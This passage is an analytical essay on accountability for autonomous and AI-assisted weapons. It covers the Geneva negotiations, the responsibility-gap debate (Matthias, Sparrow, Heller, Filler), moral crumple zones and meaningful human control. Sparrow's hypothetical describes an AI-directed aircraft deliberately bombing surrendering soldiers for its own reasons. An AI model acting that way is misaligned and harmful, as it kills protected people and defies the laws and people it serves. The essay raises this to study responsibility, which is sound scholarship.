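In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute article on American policy. Its delegates argue that humanitarian law already requires judgment where it matters, that no single threshold suits every weapon, and that fixed standards would hamper American forces against adversaries who ignore them.

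Good faith is a standard of honesty. An approver who sincerely believed the label on the screen acted in good faith, however little they could check, and perhaps so did the commander who believed that 20 seconds was enough. How much the word "care" would add depends on how much checking it demands. If it demands little, the American wording would be more likely to produce a strike for which nobody is at fault than a scapegoat.

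Israel and Russia, like the United States, opposed "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom supported it, as did Austria and Belgium, which would have preferred stronger wording that included "meaningful". Russia says human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

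China says that weapons must always stay under human control, and it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Under its 2022 working paper, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets five criteria: it is lethal, nobody can intervene while it operates, nobody can terminate it, its effects are indiscriminate, and it evolves in ways that nobody controls. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that a crew can switch off or one that does not change its own behaviour. Mako concludes that the policy leaves ample scope for on-the-loop weapons. The ban would also add almost nothing to existing law, because humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

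The November Review Conference resolved none of these disagreements. Human Rights Watch (2026) had joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Under the two-year extension, the experts will instead develop an instrument that may or may not be binding. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In the meantime, approvers work under humanitarian law and whatever policy their government has.

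### The approver's duties and the institution's

The older law still sets an approver's personal duties, which are distinction, proportionality and precaution. The American standard adds little to them because it mainly concerns the people who design, test, review and command weapons.

In the minibus case, the institution controlled almost everything that determined whether the approver could do the job, from the time limit to the training. Under the December draft, which addresses some of these factors, states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do.

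But under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability, while they "should" provide the interfaces and training that would make it fair. A state could therefore follow every "must" clause and still punish an approver who never had a readable screen. One innocent explanation is that negotiators use "must" where they think the law already binds them, and individual accountability is long-established law. Individual accountability can also apply to a commander, not only to the approver. Still, the draft has no clause under which a bad screen or a short deadline reduces the approver's share of the blame.

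Neither the December draft nor the American standard sets a minimum decision time, limits approvals per hour or requires a second source. Mako and Al-Thani see real advantages in American flexibility, but think it may become a formality without minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control of high-risk functions. They cite the 20-second approvals in Gaza as a warning, but note that American doctrine differs greatly from the rules Israel used there.

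The commander who set the 20-second limit in the minibus case may therefore have complied with everything in those two texts that concerns time. Humanitarian law is stricter. If the minibus was stationary and another sensor was available, a deadline that prevented the approver from using that sensor could breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the commander would be responsible for that breach.

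## The argument that human approval secures someone responsible

The Geneva negotiators agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but a state could keep it with people in several ways. The argument for using a human approver runs roughly like this:

1. A war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
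3. When a human approves each attack, that human can.
4. So the law should require a human to approve each attack.

Answering for a death here means being a proper target of blame, and perhaps punishment, if the killing was wrong. The claims about just war and autonomous weapons come from philosophers who were not arguing for mandatory approval. People often take the claim about the approver for granted.

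### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is about learning machines in general and mentions missiles only in passing. Matthias starts from a common view of fairness, that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts around it, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, so the operator has control over the machine and is therefore responsible for its use. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is solely to blame, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

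No manual can fully describe how a machine will behave if it keeps learning. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it went into service. The delay isn't quite a defect either, since the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does. He doubts that society can do without such machines, so he asks for changes in law and moral practice.

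### Programmer, commander, machine

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar idea to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the machine does this deliberately, knowing that they are surrendering, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

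The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. A weapon that learns will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

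The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are only somewhat unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which Sparrow rules out. He assumes that punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and that the suffering must matter to us as a person's does. For a machine to meet that standard, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if we punished it and then found it innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would save nobody from harm. Sparrow's view is the usual one, though the title of The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish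 Autonomous Robots* suggests that some disagree.

Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible. The comparison may help his critics more than him, because most people would blame a warlord who sent armed children into a village for what they did there, however little he controlled each child. Sparrow admits that an army could simply hold the commanding officer responsible for what the weapon does, but he thinks this would sometimes punish people for things they could not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer, and that armies should not deploy them.

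Sparrow's claim is narrower than the one in the numbered argument. He says that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so the officer who used them could be held responsible for the result. By that standard, the radar-hunting Harpy creates no responsibility gap. The gap arises only with machines that act, in some sense, for reasons of their own.

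### The legal version

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and its Harvard partners, examines existing law for a gap in accountability. A crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a weapon has no state of mind. Its operator would be guilty only in the rare case where they meant to use it to commit a crime, and its programmers might not foresee an unlawful attack.

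Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch argues that the doctrine would never apply to a commander whose "subordinate" is a weapon, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. Even if it did apply, the commander might have had no reason to expect a particular attack, or no way to stop it if communications had failed.

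Civil courts would be little help to the families. Human Rights Watch uses the United States as its example because it is friendly to litigation, but even there the law shields the armed forces from lawsuits over policy decisions, wartime combat and acts abroad. It also shields contractors who built a weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. A family that got past these barriers would still have to prove that complex software was defective. Among possible liability reforms, Human Rights Watch considers paying victims without proof of fault, but objects that this would neither punish nor deter anyone.

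It proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it belongs to, also argues that accountability depends on meaningful human control.

### Whether somebody must always answer

Sparrow gives three main reasons for thinking somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. He says that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rules of war also have to apply to people, since a court cannot prosecute a breach for which nobody is responsible.

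He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find someone responsible. He thinks landmines fail this test because nobody decides which passer-by they will kill.

Even so, following the condition can mean more deaths. Suppose a human crew wrongly kills ten civilians a year, with someone to blame each time, and a machine doing the same job would kill three with nobody to blame. If the condition is absolute, the army must keep the crew. Sparrow's practical worry, that wars will be fought more brutally if nobody fears prosecution, matters little if the machine kills fewer people. His point about respect still matters, but it is hard to believe it outweighs seven lives a year. The condition is more plausible as a strong presumption against a type of weapon, one that could be overridden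 if the weapon saved enough lives.

### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller grants in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill unlawfully with nobody to convict. He replies that the same is true of human soldiers, so accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if their accountability gaps are larger than those of human soldiers.

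Anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is guilty, as they would be with a rifle. Critics answer that so many people build and operate these weapons that each can blame the others. Heller thinks having many people involved may make it easier to hold someone responsible, because only one of them needs to have known about the problem. If a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen, the officer who activated it may be innocent, but a programmer who knew about the confusion could be guilty of aiding the crime.

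In other cases, nobody knew the machine would make the error. Heller compares these with a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank. A court could not convict that soldier of a war crime, he says, even if the mistake was grossly careless, because war crimes require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. Since there was no crime, the soldier's commander is not guilty of failing to prevent one. A machine's unforeseeable error leaves the same gap in criminal responsibility.

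Heller also narrows the gap in command responsibility. A commander cannot be held responsible for a weapon's crimes, but can be for crimes committed by the people who program and operate it. In the case of Naser Orić, a wartime commander in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges ruled in 2006 that prosecutors need not name the guilty subordinates if they showed that the culprits belonged to a unit under the superior's control. The tribunal's appeal judges overturned Orić's convictions in 2008. Heller finds only one gap specific to autonomous weapons, which arises when someone is guilty but cannot be identified and their group is outside every chain of command, civilian or military. He expects this to be very rare.

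Heller's argument is strong against Human Rights Watch's legal case, but he doesn't count how often humans or autonomous weapons make mistakes for which no one is accountable. He expects humans to compare badly. His argument is weaker against Sparrow, who is also concerned with moral blame. A soldier who carelessly destroys an ambulance deserves some blame even if no court can convict, while an unforeseeable software error may happen without anyone having been careless. Heller also disagrees with Sparrow about what these machines are, holding that a weapon never decides anything and only carries out its programming, whether or not anyone foresaw the result. If he is right, the aircraft in Sparrow's example killed prisoners because it was badly built, not for reasons of its own, and investigators would look for whoever built it badly or sent it out.

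### Sharing the responsibility

Other critics of Sparrow deny that responsibility ever rested with one person. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible for these weapons. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* makes a similar argument using a real crime.

During the Iraq war, Steven Green and three fellow American soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and Green killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had needed a special waiver to enlist because of his criminal record. Before the murders he had talked to a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander about wanting to kill people, and on a mental health screening form he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman blames Green fully, but also blames the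 leaders who kept him on duty when they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets.

Schieman treats autonomous weapons as tools, so the commanders who use them must judge beforehand whether they can attack only lawful targets. He fears that many people, rather than nobody, will be to blame for what the weapons do. But Green's superiors had plenty of warning. If a weapon passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way nobody had seen before, its commander would have had no warning like that intake form. Schieman's argument closes the responsibility gap when somebody ignored the evidence or should have looked for it.

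Some philosophers go further than Miller, who gives each member a share of the responsibility, and would hold the group itself responsible. They point to group decisions whose result no member wants. Suppose three officers are deciding whether to strike a vehicle. They vote on three questions separately and strike if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Is the vehicle military? | Is the risk to bystanders acceptable? | Is it too urgent to wait? | Would this officer strike? |
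|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule requires a strike |

All three officers would have refused, yet the unit attacks. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If the strike was wrong, it seems odd to blame one of the officers, and more natural to say that the unit owes the victims something and must change its rule. The same could be true of a unit that includes software. In practice, however, someone wrote the voting rule, and any of the officers could have objected when they saw that it would lead to an attack.

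This answers Sparrow only if the "someone" who must be responsible can be a military unit or a state. A state can tell relatives what happened, pay them and change its procedures. But Human Rights Watch wants individuals punished, partly because convicting the guilty helps to avoid collective blame and reconcile the two sides. On that view, group responsibility can usefully add to individual punishment but is a poor substitute for it.

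### Gaps that institutions choose

Lukas Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" by armed forces, not from the technology. International humanitarian law expects commanders to foresee the effects of their weapons within reason. If nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a given place, using it there is already wrong, and whoever authorised it is to blame.

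A good answer to Sparrow's argument about the commanding officer is that the officer may not control what the weapon does but does control whether to use such a weapon. The officer is to blame for taking that risk, however independent the weapon is, unless the officer had good reason to think it predictable.

Filler draws a comparison with a navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. The navy removes her because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her, not because she steered the ship. That works because regulations put the captain in charge and superiors enforce them. If nobody sets and enforces such rules for a targeting system, nobody will answer to the dead passengers' families, even though the armed forces could have arranged things differently. Filler also separates accountability from traceability, the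 ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output. An investigator can use good logs to find out who ignored a warning, but somebody has to open the investigation.

### From "a human approved" to "a human is responsible"

So the claim that nobody can answer for an autonomous weapon's strikes is too sweeping. The claim that a human approver can answer for the strikes they approve has more serious problems, although it gets less attention. Heller quotes Simon Chesterman, who thinks the stronger argument for meaningful human control is that humans "can be held to account", not that they decide better. Heller also quotes Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, who write that whoever pushes the "fire" button takes on "at least prima facie responsibility", meaning responsibility unless something defeats it.

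The argument might fail in the minibus case. The approval proves that a person agreed to the strike, but not that they knew what they were agreeing to or could have done otherwise. Matthias uses those two conditions to argue that nobody is responsible for a learning machine. The approver knew what the label on the screen said. Whether they had alternatives depends on whether they could ask for a second sensor or more time, and on how the unit treated people who refused.

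Matthias gives an example of an operator who issues the commands and is still not responsible. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody would blame the technician, because an operator with reduced control has less responsibility or none. He adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. The person in the strike cell could face either problem.

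Heller's ambulance example raises the same problem for the legal version. An approver who honestly believed the minibus was a troop carrier is in the same position as the soldier who honestly believed the ambulance was a tank. If the responsibility that matters is guilt of a war crime, approval has not made anyone responsible. The approver may have to explain the decision to an inquiry, which is worthwhile, but a commander who launched an autonomous weapon could be made to do the same.

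Several people who want humans to keep control concede that approval alone may not secure someone responsible. Sparrow says that requiring approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, but that a version of it remains when the human relies crucially on decisions made by AI. He asks whether we can still hold a fighter pilot responsible if the pilot's display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe and the display is wrong. Human Rights Watch's point that supervision can be too limited to matter applies equally to approval. Stop Killer Robots calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key part of meaningful human control, so approval alone cannot be enough. Filler warns of human commanders becoming "liability-bearing bottlenecks", which comes close to the charge that approval misplaces blame.

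A defender of approval can use Filler's own reasoning to argue that if a commander is at fault for launching a weapon they do not understand, an approver is surely at fault for approving a strike they cannot check. That is sometimes right, since an approver who could have refused and didn't bother to look has no excuse. But the commander normally has a choice of weapons and time to think, while a junior approver may have orders to keep up with the software and no say over how it works. Even when the approver is at fault, the fault is approving blindly, which is less serious than choosing to kill a busload of civilians, and whoever set up the work that way is at least as much to blame.

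The argument can be defended if it is limited to people who approve an attack with enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible for it. But the law would then have to secure that knowledge and control as well as require approval. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon against warships on an otherwise empty sea, knowing the weapon and the area well, may meet the same standard without approving any individual shot. Approval can add a judgment about a particular vehicle at the moment of attack, which matters most on a road where troop carriers and minibuses look alike.

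Matthias doubted that people could often meet the standard. He considered having an expert check the results of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, but rejected the idea because the program is meant for places without experts, and if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow expected similar pressure against human supervision in war, as fighting sped up and enemies jammed the links between weapons and their supervisors. They are probably right about guns that fire at incoming missiles. The strike cell has more time, at least when the target is not about to disappear. If software finds in minutes what used to take analysts hours, an approver can spend five minutes checking a minibus, provided the commander is willing to attack fewer targets.

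## Scapegoats and moral crumple zones

An approver who never gets those five minutes can still be blamed for the minibus. The anthropologist Elish calls someone blamed in this way a moral crumple zone. In a 2019 article on accidents with automated machines, she explained how people with so little control come to be blamed.

Engineers build the front of a car to fold in a crash, so that the metal takes the force instead of the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, where the human operator takes the blame. This protects the technology and its reputation, along with the designers and managers who act through it. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

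Automation takes over most of the work. The operator gets less practice, has incomplete information and must still step in during emergencies, which people do badly. The operator is also the person closest to the failure, and rules often name that person as responsible. US aviation law, for example, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. After an accident, reporters explain it within days, often from official press releases and long before investigators finish. Elish observes that when reporters write "human error", they generally mean the operator's error and not the designer's.

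### A reactor, an airliner and a test car

On 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water while clearing a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and more water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators misread the alarms, thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

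Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But they had to infer the water level from a tank, which led them to the wrong conclusion, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died.

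American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, officially nothing else has malfunctioned. An army can reason the same way about decision-support software, since a wrong label harms nobody until an approver accepts it.

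In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal and calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal.

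Elish's third main case is a self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on the driver to prevent a crash. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

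Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame and that she had been looking at a work messaging app, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. The NTSB had concluded that her personal phone distracted her.

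Elish's closest example to approving a strike is a feature that Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would choose when to change lanes, but the driver would have to approve each change by clicking the turn signal. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers could not give up their responsibility.

Elish also describes accidents that produced no crumple zone. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction was that patients complained of pain. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after accidents that attract heavy publicity at once.

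All of these cases are civilian. Elish chose them to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, rather than legal liability. Blame may work differently in war. For example, an army can often keep an approver's name out of the newspapers, and it may be investigating itself. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) applies Elish's idea to drone swarms with both civil and military uses, and warns that blame tends to land on the nearest operator unless organisations spell out who answers for what. The warning is based on a literature review rather than new evidence about soldiers.

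### When a blamed person is a scapegoat

Calling someone a scapegoat also accuses other people of getting away with something, so the claim needs conditions that evidence could disprove:

- **Blame:** a court, an inquiry, a superior or the public holds the person responsible.
- **Excess:** the blame goes beyond the person's share of control, knowledge or fault.
- **Escape:** others who had more control avoid blame, at least partly because attention is on this person.

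Vasquez clearly meets the condition of blame, and Uber largely escaped it, at least in the criminal courts. It is doubtful that she was blamed too much. She was not watching the road, and probation for endangerment may be about right for that. If so, prosecutors treated her fairly, and the injustice is that they left Uber alone.

The pilots of Flight 447 have a better claim to being scapegoats. For years they took much of the blame while the companies avoided conviction. The appeals court has since convicted the companies, though they could still win their next appeal. Whether someone is a scapegoat can therefore change as a case moves through the courts.

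Elish argues that a crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. A general can scapegoat a colonel after a failed attack that involved no automation. A crumple zone is a feature of how an organisation arranges people and machines, and it exists before anything goes wrong, so an approver might be in one for years without approving a bad strike.

Some kinds of blame look like scapegoating but are fair:

An inquiry may blame an approver for a small failing and a commander for a larger one. The approver may resent being blamed, but is not a scapegoat, because the commander has not escaped blame.

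Strict liability makes a person or company pay for harm without proof of fault. It can be fair to a manufacturer that knows the rule in advance, because the manufacturer can buy insurance or stay out of the market, and paying does not imply that it was careless. An approver whom the army orders into the strike cell has no such choice, so calling the approver's liability "strict" would not make it fair.

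Superiors convicted under the doctrine of command responsibility are blamed for failing at their own job, but they can still be blamed too much. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. If he could not have known, the blame was excessive. He was a scapegoat in the full sense only if blaming him also protected people who had more control over the killings.

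### Three versions of the minibus strike

In each version the approver has the usual 20 seconds and approves the strike.

Suppose that a second drone was overhead and the approver knew its picture could be called up in five seconds, but did not look. The picture would have shown commuters. It is fair to blame the approver for not looking, perhaps severely, but the approver could still become a scapegoat if the inquiry stopped there. If approvers in that cell skipped the second picture nine times out of ten, and their commander knew and liked the pace this allowed, the commander had more control over the failure than any one of them.

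Now suppose the approver had no way to check the target, because the screen showed only a grey rectangle labelled "hostile" and there was no other sensor. It would be excessive to blame them for failing to recognise a minibus, because nobody could have. It may still be fair to blame them for approving the strike, since the law presumes civilian status and an approver who knew they could not tell should have refused. Whether they knew depends on what the unit had taught them. If instructors had told them the label was almost never wrong, they had little reason to doubt it. In that case, the people most at fault are those who created a job in which the only useful thing an approver could do was refuse, and did not explain this.

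In the last version, the approver asks for another minute to get a better picture, the commander refuses, and the approver approves. The commander can't claim ignorance, because they heard that the approver was unsure and pressed on. But the request also shows that the approver had doubts, which the approver with the grey rectangle may never have had. The order reduces the approver's blame without removing it, and how much depends on what would have happened to someone who refused. There is no scapegoat if the inquiry punishes both in proportion to their blame. If it punishes only the approver, this is the clearest scapegoating of the three versions, because the commander had more control, heard the same doubt and went unpunished.

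The versions look the same from outside because in each one a human approved a strike on a minibus. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know which sensors were available and what the unit's habits were, and needs a recording of any request for more time. Without the recording, an approver who asked for more time may look like one who did not bother to check.

### The wish to punish somebody

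*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, offers one explanation of why an inquiry or the public might look no further than the approver. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves, and others in which they match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems. He argues that when robots cause harm, people will look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it. The robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers often will not either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. Any blame they do bear may be spread too thinly over a large team to match the gravity of a death. Danaher calls the mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of a deserving target a retribution gap. He warns that people may satisfy the wish by punishing someone who does not deserve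 it, or that others may exploit that wish.

Danaher sets military cases aside, and he sees no retribution gap with remotely piloted drones, because their human controllers can properly be blamed. A person who approves a strike looks like such a controller on paper, but if that person could check nothing, the software effectively chose the target and the approval only makes the strike look like a human choice. Mandatory approval then gives an angry public someone to blame without making that person deserve it.

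Punishing an institution may not satisfy people. After the companies were convicted and fined 225,000 euros each, Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died on Flight 447, told reporters that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). He may be right about the executives, and Danaher's argument would predict his desire to see a person punished.

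Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the wish to punish justifies nothing when nobody is to blame. He draws on an evolutionary argument that people came to feel this wish because punishing others had useful effects. It is therefore poor evidence that punishment is good in itself, and he thinks people should learn to control it, as they can try to control unconscious prejudice. Danaher could accept most of this, since he agrees that punishing the undeserving is wrong, but he worries that people will do it anyway. Kraaijeveld reports that after Herzberg's death, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

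### Excusing the careless

The main objection to the idea of a moral crumple zone is that careless people can use it to escape blame. Almost any operator of a complex machine has limited control, and almost any accident can be traced in part to a manager. The NTSB found that if Vasquez had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least to soften the impact. Elish had only the agency's preliminary report when she wrote. Talk of crumple zones could sound, to someone who loved Herzberg, like an excuse for a driver who was not looking at the road.

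Elish can reply that she never claimed operators are blameless. She says the operators' actions helped cause the accident at Three Mile Island, but objects when people stop there. The NTSB also described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works, and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. An organisation that gives someone a job at which people predictably fail shares the fault when that person fails. Blaming Uber as well need not reduce the driver's blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity.

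This reply is limited because looking away does not become acceptable when many people would do it, and because Elish gives no measure of how little control an operator must have before blame becomes unfair. Safety engineers tend to go further. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recommend assuming that the humans in a failed system generally acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could. That is a sensible starting point for preventing the next accident because it directs investigators to the design, but as a rule for assigning blame it would excuse the approver who ignored the second drone.

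The excess condition works better here because it compares the blame with what the person could have done. In the minibus case, an inquiry could ask whether a careful approver with the same screen, the same training and the same 20 seconds would have refused. If so, this approver was careless, regardless of what the commander did wrong.

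## Nominal approval and meaningful human control

The approval in the strike cell was only a formality if no careful approver could have recognised the minibus on that screen in 20 seconds. Approval is nominal when it satisfies a rule on paper but the approver makes no independent judgment. In the extreme case, a person in a room presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, take this example from the philosopher Peter Asaro and comment that a human has fired the weapon but is far from controlling it.

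A law that required only that a human approve each attack would allow someone to sit in a room and press an approval button whenever a light bulb came on. Campaigners therefore asked for a stronger requirement, which they called meaningful human control.

### A British promise

In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that British weapons would always be under human control. A month later Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, welcomed the promise but thought it meant very little. *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Article 36, 2013) cited a 2011 Ministry of Defence note about an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the software properly applied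 the law of war.

Ministers repeated the promise. In a June 2013 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), one conceded that a few defensive weapons could run automatically but said a person always set their parameters. Article 36 had already said in April that someone sets the parameters of even the most autonomous weapon, so the promise does not rule out any weapon.

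Article 36 wanted a legal duty of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In its view, one attack could include several objects, but control would not be meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed separate thought. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control had to be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks." *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the last three words and so meant different things by the phrase. Control over a weapon might only require good design and a sensible commander who switches it on, but control over an attack requires somebody to think about what is in the target area at the time.

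### What the proposals ask for

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, issued its own list of minimum standards for meaningful human control, which Horowitz and Scharre quote and criticise. Heather Roff, a political theorist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 then wrote the paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for the Geneva talks of April 2016.

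| Proposal | Information | Time | Understanding | Power to refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | The target area, the reason the object was suggested, the aim of the mission, the weapon's effects | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | A human must act to start the attack |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, including changes since planning | Enough to deliberate about the target and the likely harm | Active mental participation in the attack | A way to suspend or abort quickly |
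| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough about target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful | No minimum | A tested weapon and trained operators | A conscious decision to attack; no need to be able to abort after launch |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | The outcome sought, the technology, the context | Action while the information is still relevant | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Potential for timely intervention, by a person or another system |

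Horowitz and Scharre rejected ICRAC's list because hardly any weapon in history would meet it. People who fired catapults, for example, didn't have full awareness of where the stone would land and couldn't call it back. Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. They think the pilot is still in control, because the pilot makes a judgment using that information and an understanding of the weapon. They also point out that a pilot bombing a planned target may rely on lawyers and commanders who checked it earlier. Each person is then accountable for their own part.

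Roff and Moyes are stricter about who must judge. They don't count orders from a distant headquarters as control over an attack, and they say a human must make a new legal judgment and order the weapon to proceed before it goes from one attack to the next. But they admit that nobody has settled how large an "attack" can be. The munition launched at six, with two hours and ten kilometres of road to search, might be making one attack or a dozen. They fear that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of the word until a commander can know almost nothing about what the weapon will hit, and they want a control requirement partly to prevent that.

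None of the four proposals gives a number of seconds, and they contain little about refusal. An abort button lets an approver stop an attack, but it is of little use if the commander replaces anyone who presses it. Roff and Moyes want people to know they will face consequences "for their actions or inactions", which is meant to make them careful, but in a unit that counts strikes per day, that knowledge could equally lead them to approve attacks.

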